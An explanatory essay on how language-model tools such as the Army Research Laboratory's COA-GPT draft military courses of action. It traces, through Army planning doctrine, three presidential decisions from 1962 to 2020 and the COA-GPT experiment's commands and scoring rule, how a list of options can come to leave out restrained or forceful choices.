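# How language models draft military courses of action and shape the list of options

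## What a course of action is and how a staff arrives at a list of them

A course of action (COA) is a candidate plan for accomplishing a military mission. A commander's staff, the officers who collect information and plan on the commander's behalf, normally prepares several so that the commander can compare them and pick one. Military staffs and laboratories are now testing the use of language models, the kind of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to draft these plans, though the commander still chooses among them.

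Whoever drafts the courses of action (COAs) limits what the commander can choose. Suppose an enemy company holds a bridge that a brigade needs. The staff briefs three plans: attack at night from the north, attack at dawn from the south, or shell the position for a day and then attack. The staff recommends the first, but the commander is unconvinced and picks the third. She used her own judgment, but the staff had left out a fourth plan, which was to surround the bridge, cut off the company's supplies and call on it to surrender. By leaving it out, they had already decided that there would be an assault. The option menu is the set of COAs that reaches the person who decides. A commander can overrule a recommendation more easily than she can choose a plan she has never seen, so what is on the menu can matter more than the advice that comes with it.

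### The seven steps of Army planning

American ground forces turn an order into a list of possible courses of action using a seven-step method called the military decision-making process (MDMP). The U.S. Army's *Staff Reference Guide Volume I* (2020) describes it in detail. A later field manual, the U.S. Army's *Planning and Orders Production* (2022), has replaced some of the chapters the guide is based on, but officers still teach from the guide, as Barton (2025) does in *MDMP & Risk*.

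In the first step, receipt of mission, the staff gathers maps and orders and divides up the time, keeping at most a third for its own planning and leaving the rest to subordinate units. When time is very short, the commander may tell the staff to develop a single course of action, and then approves or refuses it instead of choosing from a list.

Mission analysis, the second step, already narrows the eventual list of options. Before anyone writes an option, the staff extracts tasks from the higher headquarters' order, lists constraints such as rules of engagement, and agrees on which assumptions to treat as fact. It then writes a problem statement, and the U.S. Army warns that the way a staff formulates the problem leads to particular solutions. Barton's model statement, for example, opens with an armored battalion that "must seize" an objective with enough momentum to draw in the enemy's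 reserve. The statement is clear, but it rules out any plan that leaves the objective alone. The mission statement also narrows the options, because commanders should take its verb from a doctrinal list of approved tasks.

The commander then gives planning guidance, which can explicitly narrow the options that the problem statement has already narrowed by implication. She may name COAs for the staff to examine and rule out any that she will not accept. The Army's reason is that the staff should not spend effort on plans the commander would never consider. At this stage the staff also proposes the evaluation criteria by which it will later compare the plans, so that nobody can tailor the criteria to a favored plan. Barton treats the problem statement, the first estimate of risks and the evaluation criteria as nearly the same list of concerns in three formats. This makes planning consistent,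 but it also means that a risk nobody notices during mission analysis will probably be missing from all three.

In COA development, the third step, the staff compares the strength of the two sides, generates options, assigns units to each, adds artillery, supply and communications, and produces a sketch and a written statement for every COA. When the commander's guidance is vague, the U.S. Army suggests that the staff start quickly by listing all the offensive or defensive tasks, forms of maneuver and forms of defense, then checking which of them the terrain and available forces permit. Such a list works as an action vocabulary, the set of moves that a planner or planning system can write into a plan. It includes cautious moves, such as defending or delaying, but not negotiating.

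Planners also check force ratios. The Army's historical minimums are three attackers to one defender for a deliberate attack, one defender to three attackers for a deliberate defense, and one to six for a delay, in which a force gives up ground to gain time. By these ratios alone, a weak unit can more easily justify defending or delaying than attacking. If a list of options favors attack, the reason is more likely to be the task than the ratios. At the end of the step, the staff briefs its drafts to the commander, who can keep, alter or combine them, or reject them all and have the staff start again. The commander can fill a gap in the list only if she notices it.

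COA analysis, the fourth step, tests the surviving plans, usually by wargaming. The staff talks through the operation in turns of action, reaction and counteraction, while an intelligence officer plays the enemy and tries to win. A legal adviser comments on each plan. A red team, if the unit has one, explores alternatives independently of the planners, but by then most of the list of options is already set. A moderately trained staff needs 30 to 45 minutes to describe the starting position, another 30 to 45 minutes for the first turn and 30 minutes for each further turn, so three hours is not enough to cover three COAs properly.

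Staffs often skimp on COA analysis. According to the U.S. Army's *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III*, observers at division exercises typically see planners move from COA development to targeting without it. The foreword to an older Army handbook, *Military Decisionmaking Process*, describes units omitting steps when planning time runs short. Software that drafts plans faster does not solve this problem and may make it worse, because each extra draft is another plan to wargame.

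The fifth step is COA comparison, in which the staff scores each plan against the evaluation criteria, commonly in a table, and makes a recommendation. The criteria have to be measurable. The U.S. Army's examples are the number of casualties, the hours before the enemy reaches a given line, and the number of changes to how units are grouped. None of these measures the risk that a plan might widen a war, which is hard to quantify. The Army acknowledges that the scoring can be crude, since simple ranking may count one gallon of fuel the same as one casualty. Gallitelli (2025), writing about AI in the MDMP, cites the "body count" that US defense secretary Robert McNamara relied on in Vietnam as a historical failure of this kind of measurement.

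The sixth step is COA approval, in which the commander picks a plan, changes one or rejects them all. In the seventh, the staff turns the chosen plan into an order and gives it to the units that will carry it out. At a higher level, *Joint Planning*, a manual for all the US services, similarly requires the combatant commands, which run American operations across whole regions, to provide multiple feasible options for decisions by the Secretary of Defense and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

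### What the screening criteria remove

A draft course of action must meet five screening criteria to stay on the list. The staff applies them throughout development, well before scoring any plan, and may reject a plan for failing just one.

| Criterion | What the staff asks | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Feasible | Can the unit do this with the resources it has? | Plans that need more troops, fuel or time than there are |
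| Acceptable | Is it worth the cost or risk? | Plans whose likely losses outweigh the gain |
| Suitable | Does it solve the problem, and is it legal and ethical? | Plans that miss the assigned purpose, and unlawful ones |
| Distinguishable | Does it differ significantly from the others? | Near-copies of another COA |
| Complete | Does it cover the problem from start to finish? | Fragments that leave out a critical part |

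Suitability is the criterion that most affects whether a cautious plan is kept, because what counts as suitable depends on mission analysis. Surrounding a bridge and waiting is unsuitable if the brigade's task is to seize it by dawn, however few people would die, but the same plan may pass if the task is to stop the enemy from using the bridge. Barton adds that a COA is unsuitable if it falls outside the commander's intent, which is the commander's short statement of purpose and desired result. The Army also includes the legal and ethical check under suitability. The Marine Corps Association's *The Marine Corps Planning Process* has the same five criteria, but its one-line definition of "suitable" covers only task and purpose.

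Different tests can rule out different kinds of plan. Acceptability can eliminate a bloody frontal assault just as easily as suitability can eliminate a siege. Distinguishability should keep the options varied, but it is a weak safeguard because three assaults by different routes can count as significantly different, and nobody has to add another kind of plan.

Some trials of AI planning tools score COAs as "viable" instead. In one Air Force trial, according to Richards and Arrington's *The Machine Staff* (2026), "viable" essentially meant that a plan could work within limits such as fuel and the mix of forces. This is close to "feasible", so a viable plan can still be a bad idea.

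### How a language model writes a plan

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict which word, or piece of a word, is likely to come next. It writes a plan the way it writes any other text, by adding one likely piece after another. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, describe such systems as "largely language-based, probabilistic, pattern-matching algorithms". A setting called the temperature controls how randomly the model picks each piece, so the same request can produce different plans on different runs.

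The prompt is the text that a user or program gives the model. For planning, it usually contains an instruction ("write three courses of action for this brigade"), some doctrine, and data on the scenario, including units, positions, terrain and the enemy's apparent actions. The doctrine is either pasted in whole or selected by a search program. Many systems also require the output in a set format, such as one command per unit from a short list, so that a simulator can run it. Where the prompt doesn't specify something, the model relies on patterns from its training.

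This sequence has no separate stage for mission analysis unless a developer builds one in. Many newer models write out some intermediate reasoning before they answer, but they reason from the same prompt. Whoever wrote the prompt and prepared the data has therefore already done much of the mission analysis, perhaps without realizing it. In the Air Force trial that Richards and Arrington discuss, a vendor had cleaned up the spreadsheets and translated the narrative material before the software received the problem. A model can also be used earlier in the process. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) proposes that a model interpret the operational plan during mission analysis itself, so that software would help define the problem as well as solve it.

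An agent is a language model connected to tools and run in a loop. It can query a database, run a simulation, process the result and move to the next step without a person writing each prompt. Richards and Arrington report that the Pentagon's Agent Network, launched in June 2026, continuously scans intelligence and operational systems and turns what it finds into options for commanders within seconds. Such a tool can produce options before anyone asks for them, so the developers' decisions about what it should watch for can affect which options commanders see.

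### Aggressive tactics and escalation

An escalatory option would intensify a conflict or widen its scope, for example by bringing in heavier weapons, new territory or another country. A restrained option would be to wait, hold, talk, withdraw or use less force than the alternatives. Both labels are relative, so a naval blockade is restrained compared with an invasion but escalatory compared with a diplomatic protest.

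Aggression within a battle is different from escalation, which starts or widens a war. Once two armies are fighting over the bridge, a commander who attacks tonight rather than waiting a week takes more risk and may get more people killed, but she does not necessarily widen the war. Between two states that are not yet fighting, a single warning shot might start one. Aggression and escalation can overlap, as when the most effective way to protect a brigade is to hit an artillery battery across an international border. But a model's tendency toward one is usually weak evidence of its tendency toward the other. A model that attacks at every turn of a battle game may only be doing the task its users set, and a model that stays calm while playing a president might still command a tank battalion aggressively.

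Most trials of tools that write courses of action concern tactics within a battle, while most of the simulations concern crises between states. In some of these simulations, models play opposing national leaders, and Park and colleagues cite those as evidence of what the models can do.

### Five points at which an option can be lost

The final slide does not show why a restrained or forceful option is missing from the menu. The plan to surround the bridge, for example, could have dropped out at any of five points, so finding the reason requires checking the prompt, the list of permitted moves, the raw drafts, the scores and the briefing itself. The reason matters because the remedies differ. A better model may improve the drafts, but it cannot propose a move that the format does not allow.

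1. **The question asked.** An order, a problem statement or a prompt can define the task so narrowly that an option no longer counts as an answer. "Seize the bridge by dawn" disposes of the siege before anyone starts drafting.
2. **The action vocabulary.** The system may have no way of writing the option down. If each unit can only move, attack or hold, a model can write the encirclement but has no command for the call to surrender.
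3. **The model's draft.** The prompt allows the option and the vocabulary contains it, but the model does not produce it. The doctrine in the prompt may be mostly about attacking, or the user may have asked for three plans when this would have been the fourth. Human planners miss options at this point as well.
4. **The screening or ranking.** The option exists as a draft, and then a staff officer, a scoring formula or a second model discards it or puts it last. A siege will do badly on any criterion that counts hours.
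5. **The briefing.** The option survives everything else, but the commander never sees it in a form she could choose. A summary leaves it out, or it shrinks to half a line under "alternatives considered".

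## When human staffs wrote the options: 1962, 2009 and 2020

Three presidential decisions show how human staffs dropped options from their lists, and padded those lists, long before software did. The advisers served presidents rather than brigade commanders and did not follow the Army's seven steps. But participants left enough records and testimony to show, at least roughly, who wrote each list, which options it lacked and whether they were added later.

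### Cuba, October 1962

On October 16, 1962, President John F. Kennedy learned that an American spy plane had photographed Soviet medium-range missiles in Cuba, and he met his advisers late that morning. No single staff wrote the options. Secretary of State Dean Rusk opened with two, a quick air strike or a slower build-up of diplomatic pressure. Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara then asked the group to accept that any strike had to come before the missiles were operational, and that it had to hit airfields, aircraft and possible nuclear storage sites as well as the missiles. The second premise worked like a screening criterion. If the group had accepted it, they would have ruled out the smallest military option, a strike on the missiles alone, within the first hour.

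The transcript from the JFK Library shows that a naval blockade came up that morning only as an addition to an air strike. General Maxwell Taylor, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wanted ships to stop replacement missiles from arriving after bombers had destroyed the first ones. Kennedy listed a strike on the missile bases, a broader strike, and both of these with a blockade. His brother Robert, the attorney general, added an invasion. "We're certainly going to do number one," the president said. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, asked whether they had decided against a political track altogether.

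The blockade became an alternative to bombing that evening. McNamara and his deputy had spent the last 40 minutes before the meeting sketching three courses of action, according to Naftali and Zelikow, in *Meeting on the Cuban Missile Crisis on 16 October 1962*. One was a political approach to Fidel Castro, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev and the allies, and another was a military attack at some level of intensity. McNamara placed between them a course "we haven't discussed": open surveillance of Cuba, a blockade against further offensive weapons, and a threat to attack the Soviet Union if Cuba moved against the United States. But when Kennedy numbered his options again later in the meeting, all three were attacks. McNamara returned to the blockade after the president had left the room. He admitted that it didn't look very acceptable, then added, "But wait until you work on the others."

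Another option, a strike on the missiles alone, was missing because the people who would have had to plan it disliked it. Kennedy kept asking about it, but Taylor told him the chiefs would rather take no military action at all. McNamara conceded that nobody had drawn up a specific plan and promised one because the president had shown interest. Its size was also uncertain. McNamara first put even a limited attack at several hundred sorties, or flights by single aircraft, and later in the meeting at 50 to 100 as a minimum. The next day, *Summary of Agreed Facts and Premises*, by the presidential adviser Theodore Sorensen (1962), listed it at 50.

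Sorensen's memo set out four tracks: political pressure followed by a strike, a strike without warning, political pressure followed by a total blockade, and invasion. It mentions withdrawing American missiles from Turkey only as a possible offer in a letter to Khrushchev, and it leaves out living with the Soviet missiles entirely. The group had agreed that the Soviet missiles did not significantly alter the balance of power, but also that the United States could not tolerate them. In the Army's terms, the group had ruled out that option during mission analysis. The State Department set out a wider range, from trying to buy off Castro to invasion, in the Office of the Historian's *First State Strategic Paper*.

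The blockade first listed was also more warlike than the one Kennedy chose. In the Office of the Historian's *Notes from transcripts of JCS meeting, October 17*, Taylor reports general agreement that a blockade would require a declaration of war. Teaching American History's *Record of Meeting During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1962) shows that two government lawyers rejected that view on October 19. One thought a declaration unnecessary, and the other thought it would weaken the American position. The blockade became a more restrained option once the lawyers had dropped the declaration.

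The records conflict about when McNamara, who has a reputation as the blockade's champion, came to favor it. Whatever his private view, he put the blockade on the list of options on October 16 while insisting that he was not arguing for it. On October 18, *Theodore Sorensen's memorandum* listed him as supporting the fuller air strike, with the blockade probably his second choice. By the next day he favored the blockade.

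At the October 19 meeting, Rusk argued that the group's duty was to give the president fully worked-out alternatives rather than a decision. The advisers split into two teams, one to write up the blockade and the other the air strike. The teams then criticized each other's drafts. They spent about two hours on the blockade and little more than half an hour on the strike. Robert Kennedy mentioned doing nothing as a third possibility but called it unthinkable.

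The president heard both cases on October 20. According to the JFK Library's *Minutes of the 505th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1962), Bundy, Taylor and the Joint Chiefs supported the strike, as did the treasury secretary and the CIA director, with minor variations. Kennedy chose the blockade but also ordered preparations for a strike on the missiles alone. Adlai Stevenson, the ambassador to the United Nations, suggested offering to withdraw the missiles from Turkey and to leave the American base at Guantánamo. Kennedy flatly refused to give up the base and put off any offer about Turkey. The settlement that ended the crisis eight days later included a private American assurance that the missiles in Turkey would be removed, an idea Sorensen had listed under the possible contents of a letter.

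### Afghanistan, 2009

In 2009 a military planning staff wrote the first list of options. General Stanley McChrystal took command in Afghanistan in June, with 60 days to assess the war and tell Defense Secretary Robert Gates what he needed. A small, closed team in Kabul worked out how many troops to request. Brand (2013), the command's historian, later reconstructed the team's work, mostly from interviews and participants' notes. *Resourcing General McChrystal's Counterinsurgency Campaign* describes six options at the start of August, beginning with no change. McChrystal had cut them to three by September 25, when he briefed senior commanders in Germany.

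The smallest option added about 11,000 trainers and support troops, and the planners thought it carried a high risk of failure. The next, which McChrystal recommended, added four brigades to those 11,000, about 43,000 troops in all, at moderate risk. The largest added eight brigades. General David Petraeus, who commanded American forces across the region, had suggested including it because the planners had been calling the 43,000-troop option "fully resourced", even though their own model showed a need for a total of 480,000 soldiers and police, most of them Afghan.

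Almost nobody involved believed that the president could send eight brigades. Transport limits also allowed only one brigade to arrive about every three months, so the four-brigade and eight-brigade plans were identical for the first year. McChrystal understood that he had 12 to 18 months to show progress. For most of that period, the largest option would have been harder politically without putting any more soldiers in the field. Brand gives no evidence that anyone included it to make 43,000 troops look like the moderate choice, although these drawbacks would have made it useful for that purpose.

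The list had no option between 11,000 and 43,000 troops. The August version had included a one-brigade option, which the planners doubted would be enough. *How Obama Came to Plan for 'Surge' in Afghanistan* (Baker, *The New York Times*, 2009) quotes an unnamed senior administration official who asked why there was no "25 number" and answered his own question, "It would have been too tempting." This was one official's suspicion and doesn't establish what the planners intended. The planners explained that the campaign plan needed at least four brigades.

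Accounts disagree on the troop figures. Baker gives the three options as 10,000 to 15,000, 40,000 and 80,000. ABC News' *The President's 3 Options on Afghanistan Troops* describes the lowest as no additional troops, which fits the discarded August list better than the September one. Accounts also disagree on the number of secret paper copies, which Brand puts at five and Baker at barely 20.

A more important gap concerned strategy. Vice President Joe Biden wanted a smaller force that would concentrate on counterterrorism rather than on protecting the population. When the White House asked about this plan, the question went to McChrystal's staff, who had already built the case for the rival strategy and recommended against Biden's. Biden also worked with General James Cartwright, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, on a hybrid plan for 20,000 troops. In Bob Woodward's account, quoted in Outside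 the Beltway's *Woodward*, the chairman, Admiral Mike Mullen, told Cartwright, "We're not providing that." President Barack Obama had himself ruled out withdrawal early in the review, and a critique in Small Wars Journal therefore blames him and his advisers for filtering what he saw too narrowly.

Obama complained about the range on November 11. "You have given me one option," he told his military leaders, in Woodward's account. Mullen replied that they had tried to present a range. There were four plans on paper, but everyone had acknowledged that two were not feasible, and the other two were variations on 40,000 troops. When Diane Sawyer interviewed Woodward for Good Morning America, she described four options from 85,000 to 20,000, with the middle ones at 35,000 to 40,000. Woodward agreed that Obama had been right to complain.

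Baker describes the same meeting differently. In his version, Gates had already shaped a 30,000-troop plan, called Option 2A, and Obama complained that it would take 18 months to get everyone there. Brand credits the president's team with three options of its own, at about 40,000, 30,000, and 20,000 to 25,000 troops. The accounts do not fully agree, though they may describe different drafts in a fast-moving process.

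Obama chose to send 30,000 troops by mid-2010 and to start withdrawing them in July 2011. That number fell in a gap between options on McChrystal's September list. The White House and Gates took about seven weeks to fill the gap, and every serious option Obama could choose from still meant a bigger war.

### Soleimani, January 2020

On December 27, 2019, a rocket attack on an Iraqi base killed an American contractor. The next day, according to a *New York Times* report syndicated by Firstpost, officials gave President Donald Trump a list of possible responses. It included strikes on Iranian ships, missile facilities, and Iranian-backed militias in Iraq. The Pentagon added the killing of General Qassem Soleimani, the commander of Iran's Quds Force, mainly to make the other choices seem reasonable. The reporters describe this as common practice in the wars since 2001.

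On December 28, Trump rejected the option of killing Soleimani, as the advisers who included it had expected. He instead approved strikes on a militia, which killed about two dozen fighters. Protesters then stormed the grounds of the American embassy in Baghdad. Trump grew angrier as he watched the television coverage, and by January 2 he had chosen the option he had rejected. An American drone killed Soleimani at Baghdad airport. The option had stayed on the list after Trump rejected it, and his advisers had judged it safe to include because they counted on his mood staying the same.

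The evidence for the Pentagon's motive comes from unnamed officials. A spokeswoman for General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, called some of the characterizations false without specifying which. Al-Monitor's *Pentagon pushed back internally on strike against Iranian military leader* (2020) reports that Pentagon officials were split over the strike in the days before Trump's order, which suggests that at least some of them took the option seriously. It is also uncertain whether the list gave Trump the idea. The *Times* reporters note that he had seen Soleimani as a target since the start of his presidency, and that George W. Bush and Obama had both rejected killing Soleimani as too provocative.

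In *Why did the Pentagon ever give Trump the option of killing Soleimani?*, three former officials, Friend, Karlin and Schulman, argue that bad military options should never reach a president's desk. Staffs normally vet options for their likely diplomatic and military effects before presenting them. But vetting gives staffs more power, because they decide which options are bad. In 1962, for example, the Joint Chiefs would have removed the limited strike.

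### Does an extreme option make the others look moderate?

Psychologists have tested whether adding an option changes how people choose among the others. One finding, the compromise effect, is that an option tends to gain support when it becomes the middle one. In an experiment from their 1992 paper *Choice in Context*, Itamar Simonson and Amos Tversky asked one group to choose between two Minolta cameras, priced at $169.99 and $239.99, and the group split evenly. Another group also saw a third camera at $469.99. In that group, 57 percent chose the middle camera, 22 percent the cheapest and 21 percent the most expensive.

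The decoy effect, also called the attraction effect, requires a more specific kind of added option. In 1982 Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto, in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, had students choose between products such as cars, beers and restaurants, each described by two attributes. The researchers then added a product that was clearly inferior to one of the originals but not to the other. Hardly anyone chose the added product, but the original that was clearly better than it became more popular. Simonson's 1989 paper *Choice Based on Reasons* reported that the decoy effect tended to be stronger when people expected to justify their decisions to others, as presidents and commanders do.

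Later work cast doubt on how widely the decoy effect applies. In *The Limits of Attraction* (2014), Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin found that it appeared mainly when researchers described every attribute with a number. It usually vanished when people tasted a drink or saw a photograph of a hotel room. That year Sybil Yang and Michael Lynn reported that only 11 of their 91 attempts to produce it succeeded. Huber, Payne and Puto replied that the effect requires conditions such as people noticing that one option beats the decoy and having no strong preferences beforehand.

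A president often has strong preferences and, unlike the camera buyers, can ask for a different list. But a staff's scoring table describes plans with numbers, much as the experiments that found the decoy effect described products. The effect is therefore more plausible in a briefing built around such a table than in the arguments Kennedy heard. How language models respond to framing is a separate question, which researchers have also tested.

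In the camera experiment, the expensive camera pushed people toward the middle option, but about one in five chose the expensive camera itself. That figure doesn't estimate the chance that a president will order a killing, but it does show that somebody may choose an option that was added to make others look moderate.

### When the list matters more than the recommendation

Suppose a leader faces a situation like the Cuban missile crisis and would, on reflection, value a blockade at 8, talks at 6, a limited strike at 5 and an invasion at 2. If her staff lists only the strike and the invasion, the best she can choose is the strike, which is 3 points worse than the blockade. She loses those points no matter how wise she is or how good the advice is.

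Suppose the staff lists all four options but wrongly recommends the strike. With probability *q*, she follows this advice and loses 3 points. Otherwise she picks the blockade and loses nothing, so her expected loss is 3*q*. If she follows the advice 60 percent of the time, she loses 1.8 points on average, compared with 3 under the short list.

That comparison is too generous to the argument, because a leader can also reject a short list. Say that she sends it back and recovers the blockade with probability *s*. If she fails to recover it, she settles for the strike. The omission then costs 3(1 − *s*), and it does more harm than the bad recommendation when

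1 − *s* > *q*

The list matters more than the recommendation when a missing option is more likely to stay missing than the leader is to follow bad advice. If *q*, the chance that she follows bad advice, is 0.6, the advice loses her 1.8 points. Leaving the blockade off the list loses her 2.4 points if she recovers it one time in five. If she recovers it half the time, the omission loses her only 1.5 points, and the recommendation matters more.

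The simple condition assumes that both mistakes lead to the strike. If the staff recommends invasion instead, following the advice loses 6 points, and the omission is worse only when 1 − *s* is more than twice *q*. The result also depends on the best option left on the list. If the short list had included talks, leaving off the blockade would have lost at most 2 points, and leaving off the invasion would have lost none. Sending a list back takes days, and in 1962 more missiles were becoming operational while the advisers talked. Any harm from delay adds to the loss from the omission.

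Adding options can also do harm if the leader might choose a bad one. In the example, a leader who ignores the advice picks the best option, but Trump's advisers thought he had picked one of the worst. If a staff adds the invasion to a list that already contains the blockade, and the leader picks the invasion one time in five, the addition lowers the average result by 1.2 points.

The argument fails when the leader has several independent sources of options. If three staffs each have an even chance of missing the blockade, and their errors are independent, all three will miss it only one time in eight. But in 1962 State, Defense and the Joint Chiefs disagreed about almost everything except the premise that the missiles had to go, so having three staffs did little to bring forward the option of leaving the missiles in place. Three staffs that draft with the same language model could likewise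 all miss the same option.

It also fails when the leader adds options herself, since that makes *s* high. Kennedy got a plan for the limited strike by asking for it, and Obama pressed until he got a number between 11,000 and 43,000. These cases probably make recovery look easier than it usually is. Both presidents had days or weeks, rival advisers and enough authority to refuse what they were given, while a brigade commander with three hours may have none of these. Historians can also study an omission more easily when somebody noticed it, because an unnoticed one may leave no complaint in the record.

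Finally, the argument fails when the leader accepts advice almost automatically, that is, when *q* is close to 1. A bad recommendation then does nearly as much damage as removing the better options, because she never seriously considers them. If she always follows the recommendation, adding the blockade to her list will not help unless someone also recommends it. The comparison therefore depends partly on how readily officers defer to a machine's draft.

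## COA-GPT: the Army Research Laboratory's option generator

COA-GPT is an experimental program that uses a language model to write courses of action for an Army commander. Goecks and Waytowich (2024) built it at the Army Research Laboratory, the U.S. Army's center for basic research, and tested it in a modified video game. They first posted the paper, *COA-GPT*, in February 2024 and presented it at a NATO symposium in Koblenz that April. The plans were simple, with one command for each unit. But they published their prompts, the commands the model could use and the scoring rule, so a reader can trace where an option drops out, which few military planning tools allow.

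### From the commander's request to a plan

Goecks and Waytowich used two OpenAI models without retraining them on military data. GPT-4-Turbo handled text-only input, and GPT-4-Vision handled input that included a picture. The researchers put everything specific to the battle into the prompt. Every request began with the same instructions, known as a system prompt, in which they told the model that it was a military commander's assistant, listed the commands it could give to units, and showed the format for its answer.

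The system prompt also contained five sentences of doctrine. They name six forms of maneuver (such as frontal attack and envelopment), four offensive tasks, and three defensive tasks. One of the defensive tasks is retrograde, an organized move away from the enemy, so the prompt gave the model terms for withdrawing and defending as well as attacking.

The commander's request came next. It stated the mission, gave the coordinates of each bridge, and listed the type and exact position of every unit on both sides. The list was in JSON, a text format that ordinary software can also read. In the experiments with GPT-4-Vision, the model also received a satellite image with the forces marked on it.

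The model's output was also in JSON. Each plan had a name, a description of the strategy and a command for every friendly unit. The description had to explain why the plan was feasible, acceptable, suitable and distinguishable, which are four of the Army's five screening criteria. On a human staff, colleagues can challenge the author of a plan on these points, but here the model justified its own plan. The system prompt reduced the fifth criterion, completeness, to a requirement that every friendly unit have a command.

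Software then drew the plan on a map for the commander, who could ask for changes in plain language and get a new version. Once she approved a plan, the program ran it through a simulator and reported the casualties. The Army usually wargames plans before the commander approves one. The model wrote a plan in seconds, and the authors estimate that the whole exchange would take a few minutes.

### Operation TigerClaw

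The test scenario was Operation TigerClaw, in which an American task force attacks across the Thar Thar Wadi to seize an objective called Lion. An earlier Army project had built it as a map for StarCraft II, a science-fiction strategy game, and altered the game's units to resemble tanks, infantry and aircraft. The American side has 16 units: nine armor, three mechanized infantry, two aviation, one mortar and one reconnaissance. The enemy has 17, mostly mechanized infantry. Unit counts are a poor measure of strength, but the American force is far short of the three-to-one advantage that the Army's planning ratios call for in a deliberate attack, and a human staff might have pointed that out.

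The order told the model to move its forces east over several bridges, "destroy all hostile forces, and ultimately seize objective OBJ Lion East". A plan to guard the crossings and wait for reinforcements would not have followed the order, however well the model wrote it.

The Americans also had no reason to defend, because the simulated enemy never attacked. The game's built-in software moved the enemy ground units to fixed positions around three crossings, where they stayed and fired on anything that came within range. One enemy aviation unit flew a set patrol. A force that stayed far enough back on the west bank would have been left alone.

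Goecks and Waytowich tested text and vision versions of COA-GPT, each with zero, one or two rounds of feedback. For each of these six variants, they generated five plans and simulated each plan ten times. StarCraft II is mostly deterministic, so nearly all the variation came from differences between plans, and the 50 runs per variant are closer to a sample of five than of 50. The published request is for "a single" course of action, so the five plans were probably separate answers. If so, no commander chose among them as a list of options.

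The researchers compared these results with those of a human expert, who played the scenario 15 times, and those of earlier reinforcement learning programs, which learn by trial and error to raise their score. The strongest of these programs needed to train on 112,000 simulated battles.

Without feedback, the text version of COA-GPT scored higher on average than all the earlier programs. The vision version did about as well as those programs and surpassed them after one round of feedback. The best variant scored 3.4 percent below the human expert's average, although the expert's scores varied more. Feedback raised the average score and made the results more consistent.

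The feedback was always the same two scripted instructions. The first was to send both aviation units directly against the enemy's aviation. The second was to send only the scout unit to one of the bridges, divide the remaining ground forces into two groups, and move them toward the two enemy artillery units. It also included the command to use. Scripting the feedback kept the comparison fair. The results show that the model could carry out good advice from somebody who understood the battle, but not what would happen if a commander gave vague or mistaken advice or asked for a different kind of plan.

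Even after feedback, COA-GPT also lost more friendly units than the earlier programs or the human expert, while destroying about as many enemy units as the other programs. Goecks and Waytowich suggest that this may be because COA-GPT gave each unit one command to follow for the whole battle, while the earlier programs and the human could keep issuing new ones. This is plausible, but the plans themselves may have led to more friendly losses, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations. Checking would require letting the model revise its commands during the battle, or limiting the human to a single set.

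### A plan made of two commands

The model could give units two commands. "Attack-move" sent a unit to a point on the map and made it fight any enemy it met on the way. "Engage target" sent a unit after a particular enemy unit. The model had no command for holding fire, waiting for a signal or moving without fighting. The sample answer in the system prompt includes a plain "move" command, but the list of permitted commands doesn't, and the paper describes only the other two.

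A model could still have approximated some kinds of restraint. An attack-move to a point on the west bank would have kept a unit on its own side of the river, and one to a point farther west would have pulled it back. The defensive tasks in the doctrine could therefore be expressed, though awkwardly. Plans that depended on timing or on the enemy's behavior were harder. Because each unit had only one standing command, the model could not write a plan to shell the crossings first and attack only if the enemy stayed put.

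The vocabulary also ruled out some forms of attack. Infiltration, one of the six forms of maneuver in the prompt, means slipping past the enemy undetected, but a unit on attack-move fights whatever it meets. The two commands therefore favored direct attacks over both subtle attacks and restraint.

The human expert had to use the same two commands. That was a fair test of skill, but we can't learn from the expert's games which plans a person would have proposed without that restriction.

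### How the points worked

The main measure of success was the game score. A side gained 10 points for each unit that advanced over a bridge and for each enemy unit it destroyed. It lost 10 points for each retreat over a bridge it had already crossed and for each friendly unit lost. If *c* is the number of crossings, *k* the enemy units destroyed, *r* the retreats and *l* the friendly losses, then

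score = 10(*c* + *k* − *r* − *l*)

The table applies this rule to some invented outcomes, assuming that each unit earns the crossing points only once.

| What the force does | Crossings | Enemy destroyed | Retreats | Friendly losses | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds the west bank | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Crosses with ten units, destroys five and loses nine | 10 | 5 | 0 | 9 | +60 |
| Crosses with ten units, destroys five and brings all ten back | 10 | 5 | 10 | 0 | +50 |
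| Crosses with all 16 units and loses them all for nothing | 16 | 0 | 0 | 16 | 0 |

Pulling a unit back over a bridge loses as many points as having it destroyed. A commander who raids the east bank and brings every unit home therefore scores lower than one who does the same damage and loses nine units. If a unit could destroy one more enemy before being wiped out, leaving it to die would score higher than saving it.

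An attack also can't score less than holding the west bank, as long as units are lost only after they cross. Each crossing earns 10 points, which offsets the later loss of that unit, so the score is zero even if the whole task force is destroyed. The published rule gives no points for reaching Lion, the objective of the whole operation, and deducts none for harm to civilians, who don't appear in the game.

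The text version of COA-GPT outscored the earlier programs even though it lost more units and destroyed about the same number. Under the published scoring rule, it could only have done this with more crossings or fewer retreats. This fits the design, since a unit with a single standing order to attack cannot decide to turn back. Part of COA-GPT's lead may therefore come more from units continuing to advance than from better planning.

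The scoring did not remove any options from COA-GPT's drafts, because the published prompts don't mention it. It only determined which program ranked highest. It would affect the commander's options if a developer used it to sort a batch of drafts and passed on only the top three. Any plan to hold would score zero, rank below almost every attack, and probably never reach the commander.

Goecks and Waytowich wanted to know whether a language model could quickly write a usable attack plan. TigerClaw starts after a higher headquarters has ordered the attack, so a staff that proposed waiting or negotiating would have been ignoring its orders. The lack of cautious plans is therefore no evidence that GPT-4-Turbo leans toward force. However, the same commands and score would become a real restriction if they were reused in a situation where the order left the commander a choice.

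### COA-GPT in 2026

According to the Army Research Laboratory's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026), COA-GPT was part of Project Convergence Capstone 6, a large Army experiment at Fort Irwin, California, in July 2026. Leaders at several levels of command can now show the software what they intend by sketching on a shared map, using an interface developed with the company Hyssos Tech. Researchers can swap components without rebuilding the system, and they refine it using feedback from soldiers.

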